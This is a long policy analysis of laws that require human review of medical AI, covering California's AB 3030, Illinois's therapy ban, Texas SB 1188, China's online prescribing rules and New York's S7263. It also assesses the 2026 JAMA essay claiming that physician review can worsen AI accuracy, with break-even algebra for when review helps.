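The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. If software tells a patient that her potassium result is normal, the message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In a letter or email, the disclosure must appear at the beginning, and in an online chat it must stay visible throughout. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt.

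Under AB 3030, the clinic can leave out the disclosure and contact details if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law therefore does not require human review, since the clinic may send an unreviewed message that includes both. The medical boards can discipline a physician who breaks the rule, and the state can act against a clinic or hospital under its licensing laws.

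Under the exception, a nurse who skims fifty messages and releases them all may remove the one warning that would have made patients read more carefully. The legislature could have avoided this by requiring the disclosure whether or not a human has reviewed the message.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois goes much further with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect when the governor signed it in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. That professional may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the professional must review and approve it. AI may also help with scheduling, billing and notes, but the client must give specific written consent before the professional uses it on a recorded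 or transcribed session.

After a hearing, the state's licensing department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act has no expiry date and gives the department no power to grant exceptions.

One of the bans forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", even when a human makes every decision. This is broader than necessary to keep therapists in charge. Read literally, it would forbid software that searches a session transcript for signs of suicidal intent and alerts the therapist, who would then decide what to do.

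The Act's drafting also leaves gaps. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the specific limits on AI do not mention psychiatrists. Read literally, the general ban would even stop a psychiatrist from offering therapy, which legislators presumably did not intend. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company with a general-purpose chatbot might argue that its product falls outside the ban for similar reasons, so people in Illinois can probably still talk to such a chatbot about depression.

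*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois.

### AI-created records in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets a practitioner use AI to help with a diagnosis or course of treatment if she acts within the scope of her licence, no other law forbids that use, and she "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence". Her review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She must also tell her patients that she uses AI this way.

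The duty applies to the record, not directly to the decision. According to a Texas Legislature analysis of the bill, the purpose is to make sure the data is accurate and properly managed. A doctor who confirms that her notes correctly record the software's suggestion has arguably done what SB 1188 requires, even if she gave little thought to whether the suggestion was right. Ordinary professional standards would still apply to her treatment of the patient. The statute sets no deadline for the review, so any requirement to finish it before treatment would have to come from the board or other law.

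The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. After three violations, the practitioner's licensing agency can suspend or revoke her licence.

### Online prescriptions in China

China banned automatic AI prescribing before the current wave of medical chatbots. The National Health Commission's *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022) contains trial rules on online care, whose title Mok (2022) translates as *Implementing Rules for Overseeing Online Diagnosis and Treatment*. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally and prohibits using AI to generate one automatically. No one may supply the drug before the doctor has prescribed it. Article 13 bars software from impersonating or replacing the doctor.

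These rules cover only follow-up care that medical institutions provide online. A patient must supply records with a clear diagnosis, and the doctor must end the consultation if it turns out to be a first visit. The ban therefore applies to the kind of repeat prescription that Doctronic wants to automate in Utah. It is less clear whether software may draft the prescription for a doctor to check and sign. The rules set no fines of their own and leave breaches to existing laws on doctors and medical institutions.

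The same document encourages provincial regulators to use AI to analyse and supervise online care, so they may use software to help check work that only doctors are allowed to do.

In February 2025 the province of Hunan told online providers that AI-generated prescriptions were "strictly prohibited". This repeated the national rule, though Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) presented it as a new ban. Health experts quoted in *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, conceded that the ban might look "conservative" but argued that software cannot replace a doctor's judgement and experience. That may be true of difficult cases, but the experts did not compare error rates for simple renewals.

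### New York's bill and the prospect of federal override

A New York bill, S7263, would apply the idea of unlicensed practice to chatbots. It would bar a company from letting its chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that it would be a crime for a person to give without a licence (quoted in PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor threatening AI providers*). The bill covers medicine, psychology, law and many other professions.

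Under the bill described in *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), users could sue for the damage they suffered, and for lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful. The company running the chatbot would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but that notice would not be a defence. A developer that only licenses its model to the company would not be liable.

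In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, argues that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice faces criminal liability, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that claims a licence. This is a good argument against impersonation, but the bill's phrase about substantive responses seems also to cover a chatbot that openly identifies itself as software and then answers a question about chest pain.

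Critics quoted in Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) call the bill protectionist and an unconstitutional limit on access to information. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares it to removing books on law or mental health from libraries. The comparison works for general questions about a disease, but less well when a chatbot tells a person what to do based on her symptoms, which a book cannot do.

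The bill has not become law. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate amended it on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, where it remained in early September. The matching Assembly bill had reached third reading but had not passed. The lawyers and critics quoted above were describing the version before the amendment. The law firm Dechert reported in April that Virginia legislators had shelved a similar bill, while a New Hampshire bill that did not include the right to sue was still pending.

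Federal law could override all of these state rules, but it had not done so by late October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report on a separate New York law, reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to regulate it, though a presidential warning does not repeal a state statute. Mondaq's *New York Moves To Curb "AI Impersonation” Of Licensed Professionals* advises companies that a future federal framework could displace some state rules.

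How far that would go depends on the wording. If Congress overrode only state laws aimed at AI, it might void the Illinois limits on therapists' use of AI but leave in place the older rule that only a licensed prescriber can authorise a drug. In the Los Angeles Times, Zikry, the emergency physician who works for an AI care company, proposes a federal minimum that would require independent evidence of safety and effectiveness and tests of whether attackers can manipulate the software. States could add stricter rules under his proposal, so Illinois could presumably keep its ban.

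### What doctors' organisations ask for

In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, told its leaders to campaign for laws that keep AI under doctors' control. Under the resolution, quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), AI tools must be "used at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable data on safety and efficacy. Taken literally, this does not require a doctor to approve each case. A physician who sets the limits for UpDoc's insulin software arguably directs it, even though nobody approves each dose. The resolution also commits the AMA to study how states might license autonomous AI.

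Avani Patel, a physician who spoke in favour of a clear policy, passed on a colleague's story about software that misread a laboratory report. It mistook a haemoglobin level of 11.2 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. A doctor who opened the report should catch that mistake easily. The story supports human review of diagnoses, but a single anecdote doesn't show how often such errors occur or how often doctors miss them.

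The American Academy of Family Physicians did not want the resolution and asked for more study first, although it too supports AI only where physicians can verify the output. The AMA and the American College of Physicians both say that AI must stay in a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. The AMA is more flexible about particular tasks in its August framework on physicians' future role, where it says it does not aim to preserve every task that doctors perform today.

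Individual doctors appear to agree with the cautious view. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, in which 99% wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions independently. Doctors know the work better than most legislators do, but they have incomes and status at stake, and their opinions cannot show whether patients do better when a doctor reviews the AI's recommendations.

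One disagreement is about which patients autonomous AI would serve. Leif Knight, a delegate at the AMA meeting, warned that poorer communities could get algorithms in place of physicians. Zikry answers that many people now choose between AI and no care at all. Both could be right, because the same software may leave patients worse off if it replaces their clinic's doctor but help people in a town that has no doctor. None of the laws described above distinguishes between these situations.

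### How a human requirement could become permanent

Critics of hard-coding worry that a rule suited to today's software will outlast it. Their lock-in argument has four steps.

Statutes are slow to change. Congress has not changed the decision-support criteria it enacted in 2016, and the Texas Legislature normally meets only every other year. A legislature may also have no reason to revise a law that causes no scandal, because patients who would have done better under a different rule do not know it.

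Employers and insurers organise work around the rule. An insurer in California needs enough licensed reviewers to meet SB 1120's deadlines. If insurers paid a clinic for each prescription renewal that a doctor checked, the clinic would lose income when the check became unnecessary. Payment can lag behind technology even without a mandate, as it did when IDx-DR went almost three years without its own billing code.

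People whose jobs depend on a rule have reason to defend it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes an official aim of "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers, although the Act's purpose clause mentions only people seeking therapy. In New York, Reason reports, Gonzalez described the package of bills that includes S7263 as a way to protect the workforce. These motives don't show that the rules are bad, since a law that protects jobs can also protect patients, but repeal would probably meet organised opposition.

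A ban on autonomous AI can prevent the trials that might justify lifting it. A psychologist in Illinois could not let an AI program treat volunteers and compare them with people on a waiting list, because the Illinois Act has no research exemption. The ban's defenders could then cite the lack of evidence as a reason to keep it.

This step is weaker when applied to a rule that lets software propose and a human approve. Suppose doctors review 10,000 AI-drafted prescription renewals, approve 9,900 unchanged and alter 100. The 9,900 patients received exactly what the software recommended, so their results are good evidence about its recommendations. Independent experts could judge whether the doctor or the software was right in the other 100 cases. The data would not show whether staff or patients behave differently when they know that no doctor will check the renewal, but could justify a small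 trial in which renewals don't need a doctor's approval in advance.

Seven states restrict AI therapy, but researchers can still gather evidence in the others. A rule adopted by every state would be much harder to test. Foreign trials might still help, though Germany has so far kept its two-reader rule for mammograms despite a large Swedish trial.

The laws also differ in how easily someone could relax them.

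| Law | What it keeps for a human | What can change without a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | The insurer's software and criteria, but not the human decision |
| California AB 3030 | Nothing | Each provider decides whether to review messages |
| Illinois therapy law | Conducting therapy and approving AI-drafted plans | None of the bans |
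| Texas SB 1188 | Reviewing AI-created records | The Texas Medical Board can revise its standards |
| China's online-care rules | Issuing prescriptions | The two agencies that issued the rules can revise them |

Illinois's law is the clearest case of lock-in. California's SB 1120 is a poor example because insurers can already use software to approve care quickly, and patients lose little if only a person can refuse it.

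### The case for firm rules, and lock-in by machines

Defenders of these laws reply that a firm rule is easier to enforce. An Illinois inspector only has to show that a chatbot treated a client with no therapist present, not that the client got worse. But this advantage is smaller when the law requires a doctor to review something, because her signature does not show whether she thought about the case.

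They also argue that the law should protect patients without waiting for proof of harm. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake with every patient who uses it, and people in distress should not have to discover its faults. Similarly, under drug law, a company generally cannot sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. But drug law also lets the company run supervised trials and apply for approval. The comparison supports a strict approval requirement, whereas Illinois offers no way to gain approval by producing evidence.

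The best reply is that AI autonomy can also become hard to reverse. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) explains how malpractice law could cause this. An injured patient can sue a doctor whose care fell below the *standard of care*, the level the law expects of a competent professional. Once software diagnoses a disease demonstrably better than doctors do, Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to treat its use as part of that standard. A hospital that relied on a doctor alone would then risk losing a malpractice case, as would a doctor who wrongly overruled the software.

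Hospitals would then employ fewer doctors to make those diagnoses, and fewer trainees would learn how. (A later section covers the evidence that clinicians lose skills when they rely on AI.) Developers would also lose a source of fresh data. If the software consistently mistakes one disease for another and every doctor follows it, the medical records will contain few cases where someone tried the right treatment. A model later trained on them could learn the same error, and there might be too few experts left to notice it.

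Froomkin and colleagues would change malpractice law so that the standard of care requires meaningful human participation in diagnosis. They accept that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the software and the doctors. They would keep people involved even if doctors' changes someday tended to make the average diagnosis worse, unless technical safeguards inspired great confidence.

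Froomkin and colleagues' worry is serious, but it does not require a doctor on every case. Hospitals could keep a smaller group of specialists who diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the software's answer. That would preserve some skill and produce independent data, and a public fund could pay for it. The options they examine include a control group and a tax on AI to support a corps of expert radiologists. The legal pressure they predicted in 2019 is still mostly a forecast. EMARKETER notes that liability rules generally still assume a physician exercises independent judgement when using AI.

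Legislators can also entrench AI autonomy directly. The Cicero Institute's bill, for instance, would require a two-thirds vote before a board could restrict a licensed AI. Removing a human requirement may be harder to undo than imposing one, because a state can repeal a mandate in a single session but may need a decade to train specialists again.

### Keeping the rules open to evidence

A legislature could give its human-in-the-loop requirement an expiry date. Those who want to keep the rule would then have to win a vote to renew it. But if legislators are busy or deadlocked, the protection ends on that date whatever the evidence shows. Calling a rule temporary without setting a date achieves little. China called its 2022 rules a trial, and Hunan was still enforcing the prescription ban three years later.

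A better approach for most clinical decisions is to let an agency lift the requirement, task by task, when the software meets a published threshold. Illinois could let its licensing department permit a therapy program once independent trials showed that it recognised suicidal intent at least as reliably as licensed therapists. The FDA already has a similar power over mammography standards. The choice of who sets the threshold would matter a lot, because a board of practitioners would be judging a competitor, and an agency that works closely with developers might be too lenient.

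Waivers suspend a rule for one company for a limited time, as Utah has done for its prescribing pilots. They can produce evidence that a ban would prevent anyone from collecting. But a company may apply to test only easy cases, and a pilot with a few hundred patients can easily miss a rare fatal error. Someone also needs the authority to change the general rule afterwards, or a successful company will lose its permission when the waiver ends.

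Scheduled review is the mildest remedy and would suit SB 1120. The law already makes insurers periodically review their software's performance and outcomes, but it doesn't require a similar check on whether human reviewers improve decisions. The state could publish how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation, how long patients wait, and how many refusals are reversed on appeal. Legislators could ignore the figures, but they would find it harder to claim that human review works if the figures showed otherwise.

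For a ban like the one in Illinois, waivers and an agency threshold would work best together, because waivers produce evidence the agency can act on. The agency should also be able to restore human review if results worsen. That power would be of little use unless the state had kept enough practising clinicians to do the reviews.

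## The 2026 JAMA essay and the experiments on doctors working with AI

An agency that could lift a review requirement would need to know whether a doctor's review improves decisions. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla, 2026), published in *JAMA* on 17 August 2026, is the best-known argument that review will soon make decisions worse. This opinion essay relies on other researchers' studies, which support some of its claims much better than others.

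### The claim and its authors

Emanuel and colleagues write that large language models already rival or outperform licensed doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing the conditions that could explain them, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases.

Their boldest claim is that when AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors working with AI. They conclude that a human who is "in (or on) the loop" to correct the software is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They predict, in words that Axios quotes, that superior autonomous AI will be ready for real work in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

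The 2026 JAMA essay excludes radiology from its argument because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians. The essay also leaves surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures to humans for now.

Accounts differ on what the essay asks of regulators. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile column in The Medical Republic, sums it up as a call for regulators to stop insisting on a human in the loop. Axios quotes a milder closing request, that policymakers and others "urgently devise approaches to workflow, liability, regulation, reimbursement and medical education". In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and a co-author ask for a willingness to experiment with models of care that put AI in control. A state could allow such experiments through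 waivers or a research exemption and keep its general rule.

Three of the four authors have business interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI and uses doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic. The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is a research fellow at the same university. The Medical Republic reports that *JAMA*'s press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study", which made an opinion article sound like new research.

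These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't make the numbers wrong. Vinod Khosla also held his views before OpenAI existed. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that he was asking in 2012 whether patients needed doctors or algorithms, and that Emanuel dismissed his predictions for years before changing his mind.

### Tests of AI against doctors

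The table lists the main comparisons of AI with doctors. Most of the figures appear in epocrates' summary and in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). The o1-preview results are from Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*

| System | Test | AI alone | Doctors | Could the doctors use the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% | No |
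| o3 (OpenAI) | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9% | No |
| AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (Microsoft) | Correct diagnosis in 56 difficult cases | About four times the doctors' rate | | No |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Exact or very close diagnosis of 76 emergency patients | 67% | 55% and 50% | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Median diagnostic reasoning score on patient cases | 92% | 76% | Yes |
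| Cedars-Sinai's system | Optimal treatment advice in 461 real visits | 77.1% | 67.1% | Yes |

AMIE held typed conversations with actors who played patients. Physicians who assessed these conversations approved of how AMIE drew out the main complaint in 97% of cases, against 50% for the primary care doctors, and of how it asked about other symptoms in 88%, against 35%. Google introduced AMIE in January 2024, so this result is old. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, also notes that AMIE worked only in text, with unlimited time and no clinical responsibility. Doctors usually see and hear the person they are questioning.

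The 20 doctors in the o3 comparison saw only 302 of the 377 cases, but that can't explain the gap. Even if o3 had been right about all 75 cases they didn't see, it would still have been right about half of the other 302.

The Microsoft study set a budget of $8,000 for tests. The tests ordered by the software cost an average of $2,396 per case, and those ordered by the doctors cost $2,963. But the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which no hospital would ask them to do with a difficult case.

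The test of o1-preview is better evidence. Peter Brodeur and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, gave the model notes from 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department and compared its diagnoses with those of two doctors. Two other doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI (Fortune, 2026). The model was right in about 51 cases, and the two doctors in about 42 and 38. A lead of nine patients over the better doctor is respectable but not overwhelming. The model also worked only from text, and nobody treated a patient on its advice.

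Hindustan Times reports that in a 2026 *Nature* study, a newer system called MIRA diagnosed 311 cases from simulated health records with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for doctors.

One trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite did treat real patients. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to have their insulin adjusted either by a voice-based AI or by clinicians in the usual way. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the AI group reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, and the other group in more than 56. "More than" usually means that fewer than half of the group had reached the right dose when the trial ended. Much of the gain may have come from frequent contact, since software can prompt patients for a blood sugar reading every day. The trial supports letting software adjust a dose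 within limits, which the FDA has cleared UpDoc to do.

In the first four rows of the table, the doctors worked without AI. Those tests are evidence that software can do a task better than a doctor, but they can't show that adding a doctor makes the software's results worse.

### When a doctor works with the AI

For that claim, Emanuel and colleagues depend mainly on two reviews and the last two rows of the table.

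The first review is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person significantly reduced performance when the AI was better. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the essay's rule, though most of the experiments didn't involve patient care.

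The second is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues treat this as more support, but finding that doctors add nothing is weaker than finding that they do damage. Hindustan Times describes an analysis, apparently the same one, in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. It would be useful to know what the teams that beat both had in common.

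The GPT-4 experiment, in which the model scored 92% and doctors who had the same model to help them scored 76%, is weak evidence against oversight mandates. Those mandates mostly require a doctor to approve or reject the AI's finished answer, whereas the doctors in the experiment could consult a chatbot. A doctor who asks it the wrong question, or never asks, gets little from it. The experiment is also old, and *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI system.

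The Cedars-Sinai study is the essay's best evidence. The software questioned real patients in a structured online chat and then recommended treatment. Doctors who had access to the software's recommendations saw the same patients and made their own recommendations. In at least 46 of the 461 visits, the software's advice was optimal and the doctor's was not.

The study has several weaknesses, though. Doctors with access to a recommendation didn't necessarily read it, so some may never have opened advice they would have followed. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, in a critique of what appears to be the same study, adds that the patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, at a virtual urgent care service. The experienced physicians who judged the advice were also not blinded.

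Some critics accept that doctors can make an AI's decisions worse. Robert Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that this happens when the AI has a curated set of facts, according to a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that he published. The physician Vinay Prasad calls the essay's central claim entirely possible. Adam Rodman, a doctor who studies these systems, said in a talk that human input had diluted the decision in some trials, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*. He also said that AI had helped doctors with communication, such as telling a patient about a medical error.

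One reason doctors reduce accuracy is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate. Emanuel and colleagues report that about 75% of the studies on the subject found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Another possible reason, covered in the next section, is that doctors lose skill as they rely on AI.

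The JAMA essay is less consistent about old models. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the 106 experiments, which date from 2024 or earlier, and to the GPT-4 study. If results from older models can't show how well AI performs alone today, they also can't show much about how well it performs with a doctor.

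### The break-even condition

The dispute becomes clearer with a little algebra. Suppose software gives the right answer in a share *a* of cases, and a doctor reviews every case. She corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The share of cases that end up right is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first part counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second the wrong answers she repairs. Review helps only if this total is larger than *a*, which means that (1 − a)c must be larger than af. In other words, she must remove more errors than she adds. Solving for *a* gives the break-even condition:

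a < c / (c + f)

If a doctor corrects half of the software's errors (c = 0.5) and changes one right answer in twenty to a wrong one (f = 0.05), her review raises accuracy only when the software's own accuracy is below a threshold of 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. If the software is right 80% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 100 of its 200 errors and adds 40 of her own, and accuracy rises to 86%. If the software is right 95% of the time, she corrects 25 errors and adds about 48, and accuracy falls to about 93%. Her skill is the same in both examples, but when the software is more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could get wrong.

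Emanuel made this argument in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, doctors who correct it "can also introduce errors". At that accuracy, a doctor who caught half of the AI's mistakes could overturn only about one right answer in 2,000 without adding more errors than they removed, which would be a very high standard for anyone.

However, the essay's rule about teams goes too far, because the threshold need not equal the doctor's own accuracy. The rule does hold for a doctor who ignores the software and gives her own answer, which is right 80% of the time whether or not the software is. She corrects 80% of the software's errors and spoils 20% of its right answers, so the threshold is exactly 0.80, and her review does harm once the software is more accurate than she is.

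A doctor who rarely intervenes might catch only one error in ten, such as a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to, but change only one right answer in 1,000 to a wrong one. Her threshold is 0.1 / 0.101, or about 0.99. She could improve software that is far more accurate than she is, because she overrules it only when she has a very good reason.

Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine to chess, but the history of chess supports this point better than it supports their rule. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, according to Medical Economics' summary, AI alone had passed even the best teams of humans and computers. If that took until the 2010s, then for some years a human could still improve a machine that was better than any human. Human help eventually stopped improving the machine's play,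 and the same may happen in medicine, but not as soon as AI first beats doctors.

Hospitals can also change *c* and *f*. They could train doctors on the kinds of mistake a program makes, or ask for a second opinion before anyone overrules it. A legislature that requires review could require measurement too. If independent experts judged the cases where doctor and software differ, as suggested earlier for prescription renewals, and also a sample of those where they agree, a hospital would have its own values for *a*, *c* and *f*. (The next section covers experiments on how many AI errors doctors catch.)

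The algebra doesn't support the words "or on" in the essay's claim. A human on the loop, who audits a sample of cases afterward or shuts the software down when it starts to fail, doesn't overturn right answers one by one. The experiments that Emanuel and colleagues cite are about individual decisions, so they provide little evidence about this kind of oversight.

### Weighting errors by harm

The simple condition counts every error as equally bad, which no doctor would accept. Suppose that an error the doctor removes would have done *k* times as much harm, on average, as one that she adds. The condition becomes

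a < kc / (kc + f)

When blood-pressure tablets come up for renewal, the software might renew a drug for someone whose potassium is dangerously high, and the doctor might refuse a safe renewal. If the first error is five times as harmful as the second, the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.98. At 95% accuracy, review would then reduce the number of right answers but still leave patients safer.

The errors that doctors add can also be more harmful than those they remove, as when a program correctly advises someone with chest pain to go to hospital and the doctor tells him to stay at home. If such errors are five times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.67. A regulator therefore can't set one accuracy level for all of medicine at which review should stop. For prescription renewals, the regulator would have to look at what happens to patients after a doctor refuses, including whether most of them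 get their tablets a few days later or go without.

Doctors may also be better at spotting some errors than others. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a slightly worse choice between two similar drugs. If doctors catch a larger share of dangerous errors than of minor ones, their review is worth more than an average value of *c* suggests. Whether they do would be easy to check, and it should matter more to a regulator than the average.

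The calculation should also include the time a review takes. In the Rwandan eye-screening trial described earlier, fewer patients went to their appointment when they had to wait for a human to grade the images. A review that corrects a few errors but causes many patients to miss treatment could fail even with a high *k*.

Emanuel conceded to Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. A regulator could count that reaction as a further harm from AI errors, because patients who don't trust a service may avoid it. But it would be hard to justify more deaths overall just because the public forgives human errors more readily.

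### Review of uncertain cases only

A doctor can review only the cases that the software marks as uncertain. Suppose the software is 95% accurate and marks 100 of its 1,000 cases, including 30 of its 50 errors. Its accuracy on the marked cases is 70%, well below the 91% threshold, so a doctor can help there. With the same doctor as before, the results are roughly as follows.

| Who reviews | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
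|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A doctor, all 1,000 cases | 25 | 48 | 73 |
| A doctor, the 100 uncertain cases | 15 | 4 | 39 |

The doctor who reads only the marked tenth of the cases does much better than the one who reads them all. The marked cases would probably be harder for her too. If she corrected only 30% of the errors and spoiled 10% of the right answers, her threshold would be 0.75, and the gain would shrink to two cases. Reading only the marked cases would still be better than full review, and it would take far less of her time.

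Jia, Evans and Porter's proposal for delegated autonomy works along these lines, and so does ChestLink with normal X-rays. The Cedars-Sinai software did something similar. According to Sensible Medicine, its confidence was too low for a recommendation in 21% of cases, even after the researchers had excluded complicated complaints and incomplete records. Its score of 77.1% presumably covers only the cases in which it made a recommendation. Someone still has to see the other fifth of the patients, so the result supports dividing the work more than it supports removing the doctor.

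The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody sees 20 of the errors, because software can be confident and wrong, and the doctor reviews only the uncertain cases. If the software marked cases at random, the 100 marked cases would contain only five errors, and the doctor would add nearly twice as many errors as she removed. A regulator who allowed this arrangement should therefore ask for the error rate among the unmarked cases and for regular audits of a sample of them.

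A law that requires a doctor to approve every case forbids this arrangement, even where it works better than full review. Requiring a doctor to review every case the software marks as uncertain would allow it, and an inspector could check compliance almost as easily.

### Whether the averages carry over to live care

All of these calculations need a value for *a* in ordinary practice, but most published values come from tests. In reply to the essay, Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, said that the superiority of AI "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Hiltzik (2026) reports in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* that Topol calls himself an AI optimist but thinks health care can't tolerate significant errors.

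The same article gives an example of live use. A newspaper columnist gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Watch and got a warning about his heart so alarming that he went to his cardiologist, who told him he was in excellent health. Topol looked at the data and found the warning baseless. One man's experience with a consumer product can't show how often such errors occur, but a doctor did catch this one.

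John Whyte of the AMA raised an objection similar to Topol's. According to TecnoAndroid, Whyte complained that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them supported the thesis. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is about the next four years. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide this year whether to drop a doctor's review.

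An internist writing in TheBlaze (*AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does*, 2026) complains that none of the studies was a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points, such as deaths or strokes. Double-blinding is impossible here because a doctor knows when she is using AI, but the request for hard end points is fair.

Emanuel accepts that real-world studies are scarce, and says this is because they are difficult to run without rules on clearance, liability and payment. That is a reasonable explanation for AI that acts alone, but hospitals can already collect real-world evidence where doctors approve each output.

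#### Getting the facts from a patient

In most of the tests, someone had already organized the patient's information into a clear description. Wachter doubts that AI will do as well when it has to collect the facts itself, because patients often don't know which details matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it read a clinical summary.

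In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One layperson described "the worst headache" of a patient's life, a warning sign of bleeding in the brain, as a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would have told the AI how bad it was. They add that AMIE asked better questions than doctors did, and that the Cedars-Sinai software got its information directly from real patients.

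Their criticism of the Oxford study is good, but it answers only half of Wachter's point. A patient in terrible pain will mention it, but may not mention the tablets he started last week unless the software asks. AMIE's patients were actors with a prepared case, and the Cedars-Sinai patients had simple complaints. A fair test would use ordinary patients with vague symptoms and check afterwards what the software had failed to ask.

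#### From separate tasks to a whole visit

Emanuel and colleagues consider their five tasks separately, but a visit to the doctor combines them. If the software misses a symptom at the start, it may choose the wrong tests and then treat the wrong disease. *Beyond autonomy* describes a 2025 Stanford study that gives a reason for caution. A diagnostic system built from the best AI agent for each step was right in 67.7% of cases, while a system of weaker agents that worked together better was right in 77.4%.

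That study combined AI with AI, so its results don't support using doctors in particular. A doctor who takes over halfway through a visit creates another handoff where information can get lost. But the results do mean that a regulator should test the whole visit, since good scores on five separate tasks may not result in good care.

Average accuracy can also hide the patients for whom review is most useful. The essay mentions studies since 2024 in which doctors matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (a heart rhythm disorder that comes and goes) and cases with atypical features. Suppose software is right 96% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for patients with unusual symptoms. Review by the doctor from the first example would help those patients and hurt the rest. To send only those patients for review, the software would have to recognise them,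 which brings back the problem of confident errors.
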